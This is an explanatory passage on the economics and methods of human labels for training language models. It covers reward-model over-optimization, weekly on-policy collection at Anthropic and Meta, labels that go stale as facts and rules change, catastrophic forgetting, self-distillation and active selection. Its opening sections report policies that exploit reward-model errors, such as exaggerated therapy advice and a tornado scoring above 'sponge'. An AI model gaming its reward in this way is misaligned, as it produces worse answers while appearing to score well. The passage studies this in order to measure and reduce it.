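*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published by Anthropic in 2022, reports that many early policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Anthropic had collected harmlessness labels by asking annotators to pick the more harmful of two answers, so the labels showed what to avoid but very little about what an excellent answer to a sensitive question looks like. The policies' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range the labels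 covered, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't have extended that range much.

The team also measured the problem directly by splitting its comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. It then trained a policy against one reward model and scored the policy's answers with both. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Since the two halves came from the same source, the extra points reflected peculiarities of that one reward model. The test can't detect errors that both reward models share, so it probably understates the problem.

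### The over-optimization law

Tracking over-optimization with human judges would be expensive, because they would have to rate large numbers of answers at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the labels, optimized policies against these smaller models, and measured how the gold score changed.

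One of their prompts was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? They generated many answers and kept the one that a small reward model scored highest. The top answer out of 10 was "A sponge", and the top answer out of 100 was a description of a tornado. The reward model scored the tornado higher than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23), but the gold judge scored it lower (−0.34 against 0.48). The top answer out of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold judge scored slightly above the sponge. Results on single questions are erratic, and the gold judge also scores some answers oddly.

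Averaged over many prompts, the results were much more regular. For reinforcement learning, they fitted this law:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

$R$ is the true reward, here the gold score, measured as a gain over the starting model. $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_{\text{init}}$. A larger $\alpha$ means a faster gain, and a larger $\beta$ means that errors in the reward model use up the gain sooner. The peak is where the slope is zero:

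$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, values chosen only for illustration, the true reward peaks at 1.8 when $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20. Further training lowers it, and at $d = e^{2.5} \approx 12.2$ the gain is gone. If more comparisons reduce $\beta$ to 0.35, the peak moves to $d^* \approx 6.4$, a KL divergence of 41, where the true reward is 2.2.

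| $d$ | KL divergence | True reward, $\beta = 0.40$ | True reward, $\beta = 0.35$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 | 2.13 |
| 6.4 | 41 | 1.65 | 2.24 |
| 8.0 | 64 | 1.35 | 2.18 |
| 12.0 | 144 | 0.07 | 1.56 |

In this example, lowering $\beta$ by an eighth doubles the KL divergence at the peak and raises the best achievable reward by a quarter. But the reward still peaks, so the same labels can't support training indefinitely.

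Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, though no simple formula related $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the number of labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same 2,000 didn't improve it.

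Under the later formula from Aouad and colleagues, ten times as many labels add only about 2.3 to the KL divergence that a policy can safely reach. That figure isn't comparable with the table, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than picking the best of several answers. Aouad and colleagues tested their formula by selecting or reweighting answers from one fixed model, without training a policy. Their labels were for answers from that same model, so the experiment didn't test how labels become less relevant as a policy changes.

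#### Why the true reward falls

Random errors in a reward model can't explain on their own why the gold score eventually fell. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve, are the same size for all answers, and have a quarter of the variance of true quality. Gao and colleagues' formula then implies that each extra point of score brings 0.8 points of true quality on average. High-scoring answers would be worse than their scores suggested but still better than low-scoring ones. The paper therefore attributes most of the $\beta$ term to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. This is an interpretation of the curves that the paper doesn't test separately.

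DPO is also prone to over-optimization, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the same law to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The law had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the law. The evidence that quality rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in the formula. Correcting for answer length, an obvious possible cause, didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

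A larger policy doesn't help much either. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. Developers can use a KL penalty to keep the policy near the answers people have judged, but this doesn't make those judgments valid for answers further away. In the experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and didn't improve the score at a given KL divergence, although the researchers warn that this could depend on their training settings.

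The gold judge also doesn't reproduce human judges' mistakes, which can cause over-optimization too. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

### Collecting labels in rounds

Developers can instead use on-policy collection, in which they collect comparisons of the current model's answers, retrain the reward model and continue training from there. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) contrasts such "online" training with the more common "offline" kind, in which developers collect all the comparisons once, from fixed models.

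Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit. If a developer divides the total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the true reward becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $d = 8$, one round gives 1.3, two give 3.6 and four give 5.8. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 2.2 but requires twice as many reward models, each with its own fresh labels. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which the paper tested. The estimate must also fail beyond some number of rounds, because $\log k$ has no upper limit.

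In 2022, Anthropic was already updating its reward models and policies roughly every week. Annotators compared answers from the best current policies, and the team added these comparisons to its existing data and trained new models on all of it. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so the team had annotators talk to several versions at once.

It also ran a controlled experiment with two policies, each of which learned from about 44,000 comparisons. The first policy's comparisons were mostly of answers from early models. The second policy's were split equally between answers from early models, answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and answers from the weekly updated models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Since the number of labels was the same, the improvement came from which answers people had judged, though the greater variety of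 the second set may explain part of it.

Meta followed a similar process on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the company collected 27,540 demonstrations and then 1,418,091 comparisons, in 14 weekly batches. The first batch contained 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356, because Meta kept adding annotators and they got faster with practice. At the $2.78 worked out earlier for a five-minute comparison, the comparisons would have cost about $3.9 million. Meta used the growing dataset to train five successive RLHF versions of its chat model. Each version wrote different kinds of answers from the last, and a reward model that hadn't been trained on them could quickly become less accurate. So before each new round, Meta collected comparisons of answers from the latest versions.

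New comparisons also became harder to make. As Llama 2's answers improved, annotators increasingly rated one answer only "negligibly better" than the other or said they were unsure. The helpfulness reward model predicted their choice in 81% of pairs where they rated one answer "significantly better", but in only 55% of these near-ties. Anthropic saw the same trend. Its final reward model was 74% accurate on answers from early models, 70% on the selected answers and 67% on those from the weekly updated models. The new labels are more relevant to the current model, but a developer may need more of them to learn as much as from the earlier ones.

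Replacing all the old data would be a mistake, though. At one stage, Meta trained each version only on the best answers from the previous one. RLHF-V3 got worse at writing rhyming poems, and adding the best answers from earlier versions solved the problem. Meta also mixed older comparisons from public datasets, many of them about other models' answers, into the reward model's training data and saw no harm.

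*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of refresh across 15 versions of Meta's social chatbots, built between January 2024 and September 2025. For each new version, the team rebuilt part of the training data from recent conversations. It tried to make each step large enough for progress but small enough to avoid overfitting, the same trade-off as in Gao and colleagues' law. Seven of the eight versions tested after launch increased users' engagement. But engagement isn't the same as quality, and the tests didn't compare these versions with one trained on old labels.

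### Ordering labels for a model that doesn't exist yet

On-policy collection is hard to schedule. The most useful comparisons use answers from a model that the developer hasn't trained yet, but the developer has to book annotators weeks ahead. It can't always postpone the work. Lambert explains that vendors plan their workforces weeks or months in advance, much as AI developers plan the use of their chips.

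In the six-week contract described earlier, the team hopes to see the data improve its model by the fourth or fifth week. To keep the later batches on-policy, it has to train a new version, test it and give it to the annotators while the contract is running. If a training run fails in the fourth week, the next batches arrive anyway, and the annotators must compare answers from an outdated model or from a new one that the team doesn't trust. According to Lambert, teams new to this can end up paying for the final weeks of data from models they have little confidence in. On a $500,000 contract with equal batches, the last two weeks cost about $167,000, and even accurate labels from those weeks may apply to answers that no later model will give.

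A team could avoid the rush by sampling responses from one fixed model for all six weeks. But if the team keeps training in the meantime, each batch will be further from the current policy than the last. Smaller, more frequent rounds keep the labels closer to the current model, though they require more training runs and more coordination with the vendor.

How much a delay matters is uncertain. Lambert acknowledges that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, and he infers it partly from the repeated rounds in published accounts of Claude and Llama 2. Labels from a closely related model are still useful, so a batch that arrives one version late should keep some of its value.

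### Reusing old labels

Demonstrations stay useful longer. Developers usually apply them directly to a pre-trained model, so they don't need to match the answers of an earlier chat model. The training loss also doesn't require a contrast between a better and a worse answer. A developer can therefore reuse the same demonstrations on the next pre-trained model, and Lambert says that buying them is less time-sensitive.

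Handwritten demonstrations may become less useful as a model improves. Meta's researchers examined 180 examples and were surprised that their fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the handwritten ones. They stopped buying demonstrations and spent more on comparisons. In Anthropic's 2022 tests, crowdworkers preferred its model's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the company cautioned that this might not hold for real-world tasks. Once a model writes better than the annotators, further supervised fine-tuning on their answers can make it worse, because the training pushes it toward their wording even where its own was better.

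Recent work suggests that old comparisons are poor training data for a newer model when used in the ordinary way. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, with DPO on pairs of its own answers and improved it in 10 of 14 settings. When the pairs came from another model, aya-3B, the gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative. The paper concludes that whether the model wrote the answers itself matters more than how good they are. Aya-3B is a smaller model, but its answers worked well for training aya-3B itself.

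*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) tested Amazon's large stock of human corrections to the output of earlier translation systems. A newer model, GPT-OSS 120B, often translated better than the corrected versions, so copying the corrections could make it worse. But they contained useful information about the company's preferred style, such as using everyday Hindi words instead of formal ones.

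DPO can't separate the two. Its loss depends only on the gap between the implied rewards of the corrected translation, $s_w$, and the original, $s_l$. If the gap is 1, the loss is 0.31 whether the pair $(s_w, s_l)$ is (1, 0), (0, −1) or (−1, −2). In the first case, the model has become more likely to produce a correction that may be worse than its own translation. Leaving out one refinement, the loss that Dhaipule and colleagues propose is

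$$\mathcal{L} = \sigma(s_w) - \sigma(s_w - s_l) + \lambda\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_b$ is the newer model's own translation before training, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the last term. For the same three pairs, the first two terms give 0, −0.23 and −0.46. Training therefore tends to make both old translations less likely, especially the uncorrected one, without treating the correction as an answer to imitate. The last term adds a penalty if $y_b$ becomes less likely than it was before training. The refinement limits how far the probabilities can shift at each token.

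Dhaipule and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to measure the share of translated segments that passed seven quality checks. For English to Hindi, DPO lowered this share by 0.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrections raised it by 1.8 points, and the new method raised it by 14.9. Professional translators who assessed 2,000 segments found a similar gain of 13.8 points, but the share passing the accuracy check fell by 3.5 points. Dhaipule and colleagues argue that the method's three parts work only in combination, although a version without the token-level refinement still gained 7.4 points.

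The gain for English to Turkish was 4.6 points. The Hindi training set contained 24,000 corrections that a language model had selected for improvements in style and punctuation, while the Turkish set contained 10,000 unselected corrections. Selecting old labels that the model could still learn from may therefore have contributed much of Hindi's larger gain, though the languages and dataset sizes also differ. Selection alone wasn't enough, since training with DPO on the same 24,000 Hindi corrections produced no gain.

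## Why labels go out of date as the world changes

Labels can also go out of date when facts, rules, or users and their tasks change, even if the model stays the same.

A demonstration from June 2024 that correctly named Rishi Sunak as Britain's prime minister became wrong on 5 July, when Keir Starmer took office.

Rules matter most in content moderation, where annotators judge posts and advertisements against a written policy. Suppose a platform bans all advertisements for online pharmacies, so an annotator marks one from a licensed pharmacy as a violation. If the platform later allows licensed pharmacies, the label becomes wrong although the advertisement is the same. According to *Case as Judge* (2026), which describes a moderation system, a policy revision can also add new categories. Old labels help little with new categories, because nobody has checked the old items for them. At worst,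 a team needs a completely new training set, as Krause and Chang observe about advertising at Google in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025).

Users change their vocabulary as well as their requests. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", which used to mean only ham but has become a British political insult. An annotator who once marked "the pub was full of gammon" as harmless might now have to mark it as abuse. Other labels stay correct but no longer cover what users do. *Opir* (2026) cites a finding that toxicity classifiers trained on social media did much worse on conversations with chatbots, which contain more role-play and instructions.

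### How quickly old labels lose value

Some classifiers lose accuracy as their training data ages. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) followed one that predicted engagement with questions on Stack Exchange. It became steadily less accurate without retraining, but retraining on recent data every 13 weeks largely restored its performance.

The evidence on hate speech looks just as clear at first. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested how well 20 models could find hateful Reddit comments from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines the share of hateful comments it finds with the share of comments it flags that are in fact hateful, fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022.

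But most of that fall comes from a change in the mix of posts. Judging from the published scores, about half of the 2017 posts were hateful, compared with about 30% in 2022. When hateful posts are rarer, a model with the same error rates wrongly flags more harmless posts for each hateful one it catches, which lowers F1. GPT-4o found about 80% of the hateful posts in both years. It wrongly flagged about 30% of the harmless posts from 2017 and 36% of those from 2022, but the 2017 sample was so small that chance could explain the difference.

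A second experiment by Di Bonaventura and colleagues avoids this problem. They replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word of the same meaning, so the correct label stayed the same. GPT-4o gave a different label 9.4% of the time, and six of the 20 models did so more than 10% of the time. Some of these changes may reflect a general sensitivity to wording.

Overall statistics can hide a decline in one area. *DriftGuard* (2026) monitored a stream of online comments that never changed enough as a whole to set off its general alarm. But its monitor for attacks on identity groups did go off, and the classifier had become slightly more likely to miss toxic comments.

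#### Changing preferences

Preferences are harder to track because people are inconsistent even when their views haven't changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 choices, and six of the scenarios appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were up to three days apart. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated scenario 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when there were reasons to favor each patient.

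Ordinary inconsistency explains part of this, since some of the repeats came within one session. There was also weak evidence that people's preferences really changed. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and agreement between these models fell as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Among the 153 least stable participants, in three of four tests, a model trained on one session made more errors on later choices as time passed.

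This makes it risky to check old labels by asking the same judges again. If people change 10% of their answers by chance, rechecking 10,000 labels that are still good would make 1,000 look out of date. It is also unclear which answer to keep. Many participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or perhaps because they were tired. The study lasted at most two weeks and asked laypeople about imaginary patients, so it is weak evidence of how much a physician's judgments change in a year.

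### Keeping up with changing facts

A model can receive every new fact and still give the old answer. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called OAKS, which feeds a model a long text in pieces of about 2,000 tokens and repeats the same questions after every piece. The correct answer to each question changes 4.7 times on average.

OAKS has about 1,200 questions that involve tracking, counting and comparing things in synthetic texts, and 870 multiple-choice questions on 39 novels. Freelancers who knew the novels checked the answers and evidence at every point, for a total of $17,400. That is only $20 for each question in the final set, although an average novel has 78 points to check. Because a finished novel's plot never changes, nobody will have to pay for those labels again.

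| Questions | Synthetic texts | Novels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39.4% | 57.5% |
| Answer changes rarely | 42.2% | 65.4% |
| Answer changes often | 33.3% | 53.0% |

These are average accuracies across 14 models. Guessing would get about 18% on the novels. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model on the synthetic texts, reached 66.3% there and 75.5% on the novels.

The models often changed their answers when they shouldn't have. On the synthetic texts, several models that were analyzed more closely switched to the right answer 38% of the time when the truth had just changed, and stuck with a wrong one 21% of the time. When nothing had changed, they switched to a wrong answer 32% of the time. Because the truth stays the same at 94% of the points, these needless switches cause much of the error. Letting a model reason before answering helped considerably, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 43% to 60%.

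All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better. OAKS also puts the facts in the prompt and never changes the model's weights, so it tests how well a model reads updates, not whether fine-tuning on them works.

### The cost of replacing labels

Suppose a developer needs 10,000 labels to stay valid, and half of any set of labels expire within a year. If the developer replaces each label as soon as it expires, the number of replacements per month is

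$$\frac{N\ln 2}{H} = \frac{10{,}000 \times 0.693}{12} \approx 580$$

Here $N$ is the number of labels and $H$ is their half-life in months. Over a year this comes to about 6,900 labels, more than the 5,000 that expire from the original set, because some of the replacements expire too.

The replacements cost about $390,000 a month at $675 each, the price worked out earlier for a difficult medical judgment. That is $4.7 million a year, or about 70% of what the original set cost. The work would require about 17 physicians, each working 20 hours a week indefinitely.

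The one-year half-life is an assumption, and the cost depends heavily on it:

| Half-life | Replacements per month | Monthly cost at $675 | Monthly cost at $2.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2,310 | $1,560,000 | $6,400 |
| 1 year | 580 | $390,000 | $1,600 |
| 5 years | 116 | $78,000 | $320 |

The formula also assumes that the same proportion of labels expires every month, which is unlikely. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) fine-tuned a model once on part of a stream of user queries, then tested it on later parts. The model lost most of its advantage over an untuned one in the first step and then levelled off. That pattern would make sense if some labels expire quickly and others hardly at all. If 2,000 of the 10,000 labels had a half-life of three months and the rest never expired, the developer would need 460 replacements a month. This would lower the bill by only a fifth,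 but the developer would have to monitor only those 2,000 labels.

Rule changes are more abrupt. If one policy revision spoils 3,000 labels, the developer suddenly needs $2 million of new ones.

The calculation leaves out the cost of finding the expired labels. A developer could avoid the search by labelling all new data. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) tested this with a classifier that recognises devices from their network traffic. Retraining on everything almost eliminated the loss of accuracy but took about 3.4 million labels over two years.

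### Why training on the new labels isn't enough

Suppose the developer buys 580 replacements and fine-tunes the model on them alone. The training loss covers only those examples, so it doesn't penalize changes that make other answers worse. Some other answers usually do get worse, because the same weights produce all the model's answers. This loss of earlier abilities is called *forgetting*, or *catastrophic forgetting* when it is severe.

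The simplest remedy is *replay*, mixing old data with the new. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a fine-tuned version of the open model Nemotron 3 Super. The developers mixed in some of Nemotron's original post-training data and text that the unmodified Nemotron had generated. Generated text is especially useful when the original data isn't public. But old data can contain outdated labels, and a developer who replays the Sunak demonstration alongside a new one about Starmer teaches the model both answers.

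#### Training on the model's own answers

How much a model forgets depends on where the training answers come from. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, some by SFT and others by reinforcement learning with a reward for success, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. As the reinforcement learning copies improved at the new task, their scores on these benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT copies reached similar results on the new task only by losing earlier abilities, most sharply when they learned maths.

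Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from one number:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

$\tau$ is the new task, $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi$ is the model afterwards. The formula measures how much the model's answers to the new prompts have changed. A quadratic function of this number explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier, and 71% in the language models. A developer can calculate the number without testing every old ability, which would be impossible.

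Reinforcement learning usually moves a model less because it starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A 30% of the time, correctly in style B 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 60%. Rewarding every correct answer should lead to 75% A and 25% B, which keeps the original ratio. The KL divergence from the original model is then $\log 2.5$, or 0.9. If all the demonstrations are in style B, SFT leads towards 100% B, a divergence of $\log 10$, or 2.3. Both models are now always right, but the second has moved much further. (This example measures KL divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above, as the paper's proof does. In the image classifier, that version predicted forgetting nearly as well.)

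Reinforcement learning also learns from wrong answers, but Shenfeld and colleagues ruled this out as the main reason it forgets less than SFT. A version that learned only from the model's correct answers forgot about as little as full reinforcement learning, while a method that used other models' right and wrong answers forgot about as much as SFT. In the image classifier, SFT on correct labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model forgot even less than reinforcement learning, so demonstrations aren't harmful in themselves.

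Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. They found that the KL penalty made little difference to forgetting in most cases. Their most practical finding is that the answers can be slightly out of date. SFT on correct answers the model generated at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting, but answers generated only once, before training, were not enough. Lowering the learning rate of ordinary SFT also reduced forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task.

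On-policy training has drawbacks too. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a small Qwen model's internal workings but learned the new task more slowly than SFT. Reinforcement learning also needs a reward, and a program can't easily check whether an answer follows a revised moderation policy. The experiments used fairly small models, so it is unclear how well the KL rule holds for the largest ones.

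#### Small added weights

Another common precaution is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. The developer trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. If the result is bad, removing the addition restores the original model exactly.

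While the addition is in place, though, it can still change the model's answers to old questions. The image classifier experiments in *RL's Razor* didn't test LoRA, but they give some reason for caution. The size of the weight change explained only 34 to 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on the measure used. Some models changed a lot without forgetting, and others forgot after small changes. Training fewer weights therefore doesn't guarantee a model will keep its abilities.

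#### Forgetting during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can still forget parts of the task it is learning. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, collected the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for SFT twice, once in their original order and once shuffled. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights learning to code, the two versions compare as follows:

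| Order of the same answers | Best gain reached | Lost again by the end | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.8 points | 12.4 points | 53.2% |
| Shuffled | 37.5 points | 4.3 points | 57.0% |

The data were identical, so the order caused the difference. Reinforcement learning stops updating on questions that the model always answers correctly, so the model can gradually forget how to solve them. Replaying earlier successes during the ordered SFT reduced the losses in all six settings Shen and colleagues tried, although first-attempt accuracy fell slightly in three of them. In reinforcement learning, replay reduced forgetting and gave similar or better final accuracy. These results don't contradict *RL's Razor*, which measured abilities unrelated to the training task.

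#### Self-distillation

Many replacement labels are demonstrations with no reward attached. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use such demonstrations to train a model on-policy, on answers it writes itself. The model writes an answer after seeing only the question. A second copy of the model, which also sees the demonstration, assigns probabilities to each token of that answer. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's, so the model learns from the demonstration without having to copy its wording.

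On a tool-use task, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time with a demonstration in view. Seeing the demonstration moved its answers about half as far from the original model's as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did (0.68 against 1.26 in KL divergence). When one model then learned three skills in sequence, it kept the earlier skills with self-distillation, but with SFT it began to lose each skill as soon as it started on the next.

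The method needs about 2.5 times as much compute as SFT and takes four times as long. It also relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better with a 7-billion-parameter model and 7 points better with a 14-billion-parameter model.

Self-distillation can also damage models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models, each guided by a copy of itself that had seen the full solution, and all five got worse at competition maths. The smallest fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%, while one from the OLMo family lost less than a percentage point. A copy that has seen the solution expresses less doubt, so training discouraged words like "wait"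 and "maybe", which often come just before a model corrects itself. Showing the copy only the final answer did less harm.

Shenfeld and colleagues got a better result with an OLMo reasoning model on medical questions. Self-distillation raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%, while SFT on short answers lowered it to 23.5%. Self-distillation may work well for teaching a reasoning model a new subject, but less well for problems where the model already depends on long reasoning.

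### Adapting without relabelling

#### Retrieval

Retrieval deals with changes in facts. A search system finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt, so a current article about Starmer can correct the answer without anyone rewriting the old demonstration. In 2026, Shenfeld and colleagues tested the ideal case, in which the model always receives the right article, using questions about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The model's answers were correct in every detail 91% of the time.

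Real search systems sometimes find the wrong article, or an old one. In OAKS, retrieving selected passages instead of giving models the whole text so far made little difference to average accuracy, which rose by 0.4 points on questions whose answers rarely changed and fell by 0.8 points on those whose answers changed often. Kim and colleagues point out that search becomes difficult when many passages are about the same thing, as they will be when a fact keeps changing. The search model can go out of date too. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that developers usually train it on a fixed collection of documents, and that it gets worse at finding newer material.

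#### Synthetic text from new documents

Developers can also train new facts into the weights, but they need more than the documents themselves. For the disasters, the researchers compared several methods:

| Method | Fully correct | Correct on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers generated from them | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
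| Right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed international aid in 2025. The generated questions and answers contained about five times as much text as the articles, so each fact appeared in the training text in several forms. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) similarly expands small specialised collections into larger and more varied training text.

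Both methods replace human work on facts, but the disaster test was easy in one respect: the events were new, so the model had no old answers to unlearn. Changing an answer from Sunak to Starmer may be harder, especially if thousands of older documents still name Sunak.

#### Policies that the model reads

Written policies handle changes in rules. *CoPE* (2025) describes a small model that reads a moderation policy each time it judges a piece of content. Its developers trained it on contradictory examples so that it had to follow the policy it was given rather than memorise a single set of rules. A platform that decides to allow licensed pharmacies can edit a sentence of the policy without collecting new training labels. *Case as Judge* also avoids retraining by updating a library of decided cases that its system consults, but someone still has to decide those cases.

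People also have to check that the model applies the new wording as intended. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system in which a language model labels content according to a written policy. The team compares the model's labels with those of policy experts before using it for a policy, then sends a random sample of each day's items to human reviewers and periodically refreshes the expert labels. Such checks need far fewer labels than training a new classifier, but these labels also go out of date when the rules change.

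#### New users and new tasks

None of these substitutes deals fully with changes in users and their tasks. Retrieval can supply the meaning of a new insult, and a revised policy can ban it, but someone first has to notice that people are using it. Software can help detect such changes. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) estimates how likely a safety classifier's verdicts are to be correct and monitors those estimates for changes without new labels.

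Once developers know about the change, they need annotators or current users to judge the new material, though they may not need many judgments. In *DriftGuard*'s tests, updating a toxicity classifier on risky and uncertain examples gave a better balance between catching toxic comments and overall accuracy than updating it on a random balanced sample.

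## Getting more from each human label

A developer who can afford 1,000 labels can usually choose from millions of items. Labeling many of these items would not improve the model, because it already handles them well. *Active selection*, also called active learning, tries to pick the items whose labels will improve the model most. Developers can also save people's time by asking them only to correct an AI's labels, or get more information from each judgment by asking for written reasons as well as a score.

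### Choosing what people judge

Active selection usually works in a loop. The developer trains a model on a small set of labels, uses it to pick a batch of unlabelled items, pays people to label them, and trains again on the larger set. Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, describe two broad families of selection rules. Rules in the first family score each item separately, often by how uncertain the model's prediction is, while those in the second assess the items together to pick a varied or representative batch. Some rules combine the two approaches, because the ten most uncertain items might be near-copies of each other.

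A rule for choosing which examples to label has to beat random selection, which takes no extra work and draws from the whole pool. Margatina and Aletras cite many studies in which active selection did not beat it.

Part of the difficulty is that a prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Suppose a reward model gives answer A a 50% chance of beating answer B. The answers may be equally good, in which case annotators will split evenly and another label adds little. Or nearly everyone may prefer A, and the reward model hasn't learned that yet. A developer can tell these cases apart with an *ensemble*, a group of models trained to make the same prediction. The information to expect from one label is

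$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to A winning, $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities and $N$ is the number of models. If every model predicts 50%, the label is worth 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the label is worth 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, because it shows which half is probably right.

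In a real example from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. Of all the pairs among 16 answers, the paper's ensemble rated "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative to compare, and "positive" and "Neutral", which mean different things, as the most informative.

### Sending borderline cases to experts

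Krause and Chang select advertisements for Google's safety experts to review. Fewer than 1% of ads in normal traffic are clickbait, so an expert who read 400 random ads would find about four at most.

Their system starts with a language model that has not been fine-tuned for the task and uses a written description to label a large set of ads as clickbait or benign. Software groups similar ads within each label and finds where clickbait groups overlap benign ones. Experts then judge the closest pairs of ads with opposite labels in those overlaps. If there are too many pairs, the system prioritizes those that cover more of the range of ads. It fine-tunes the model on a random subset of the expert labels and tests it on the rest. The loop repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or stops improving.

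Krause and Chang tried this with two sizes of Google's Gemini Nano model on an easier and a harder task. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers. The table gives each model's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Model and task | Trained on crowd labels | Trained on selected expert labels | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
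| 1.8 billion weights, easier | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion weights, harder | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion weights, easier | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion weights, harder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

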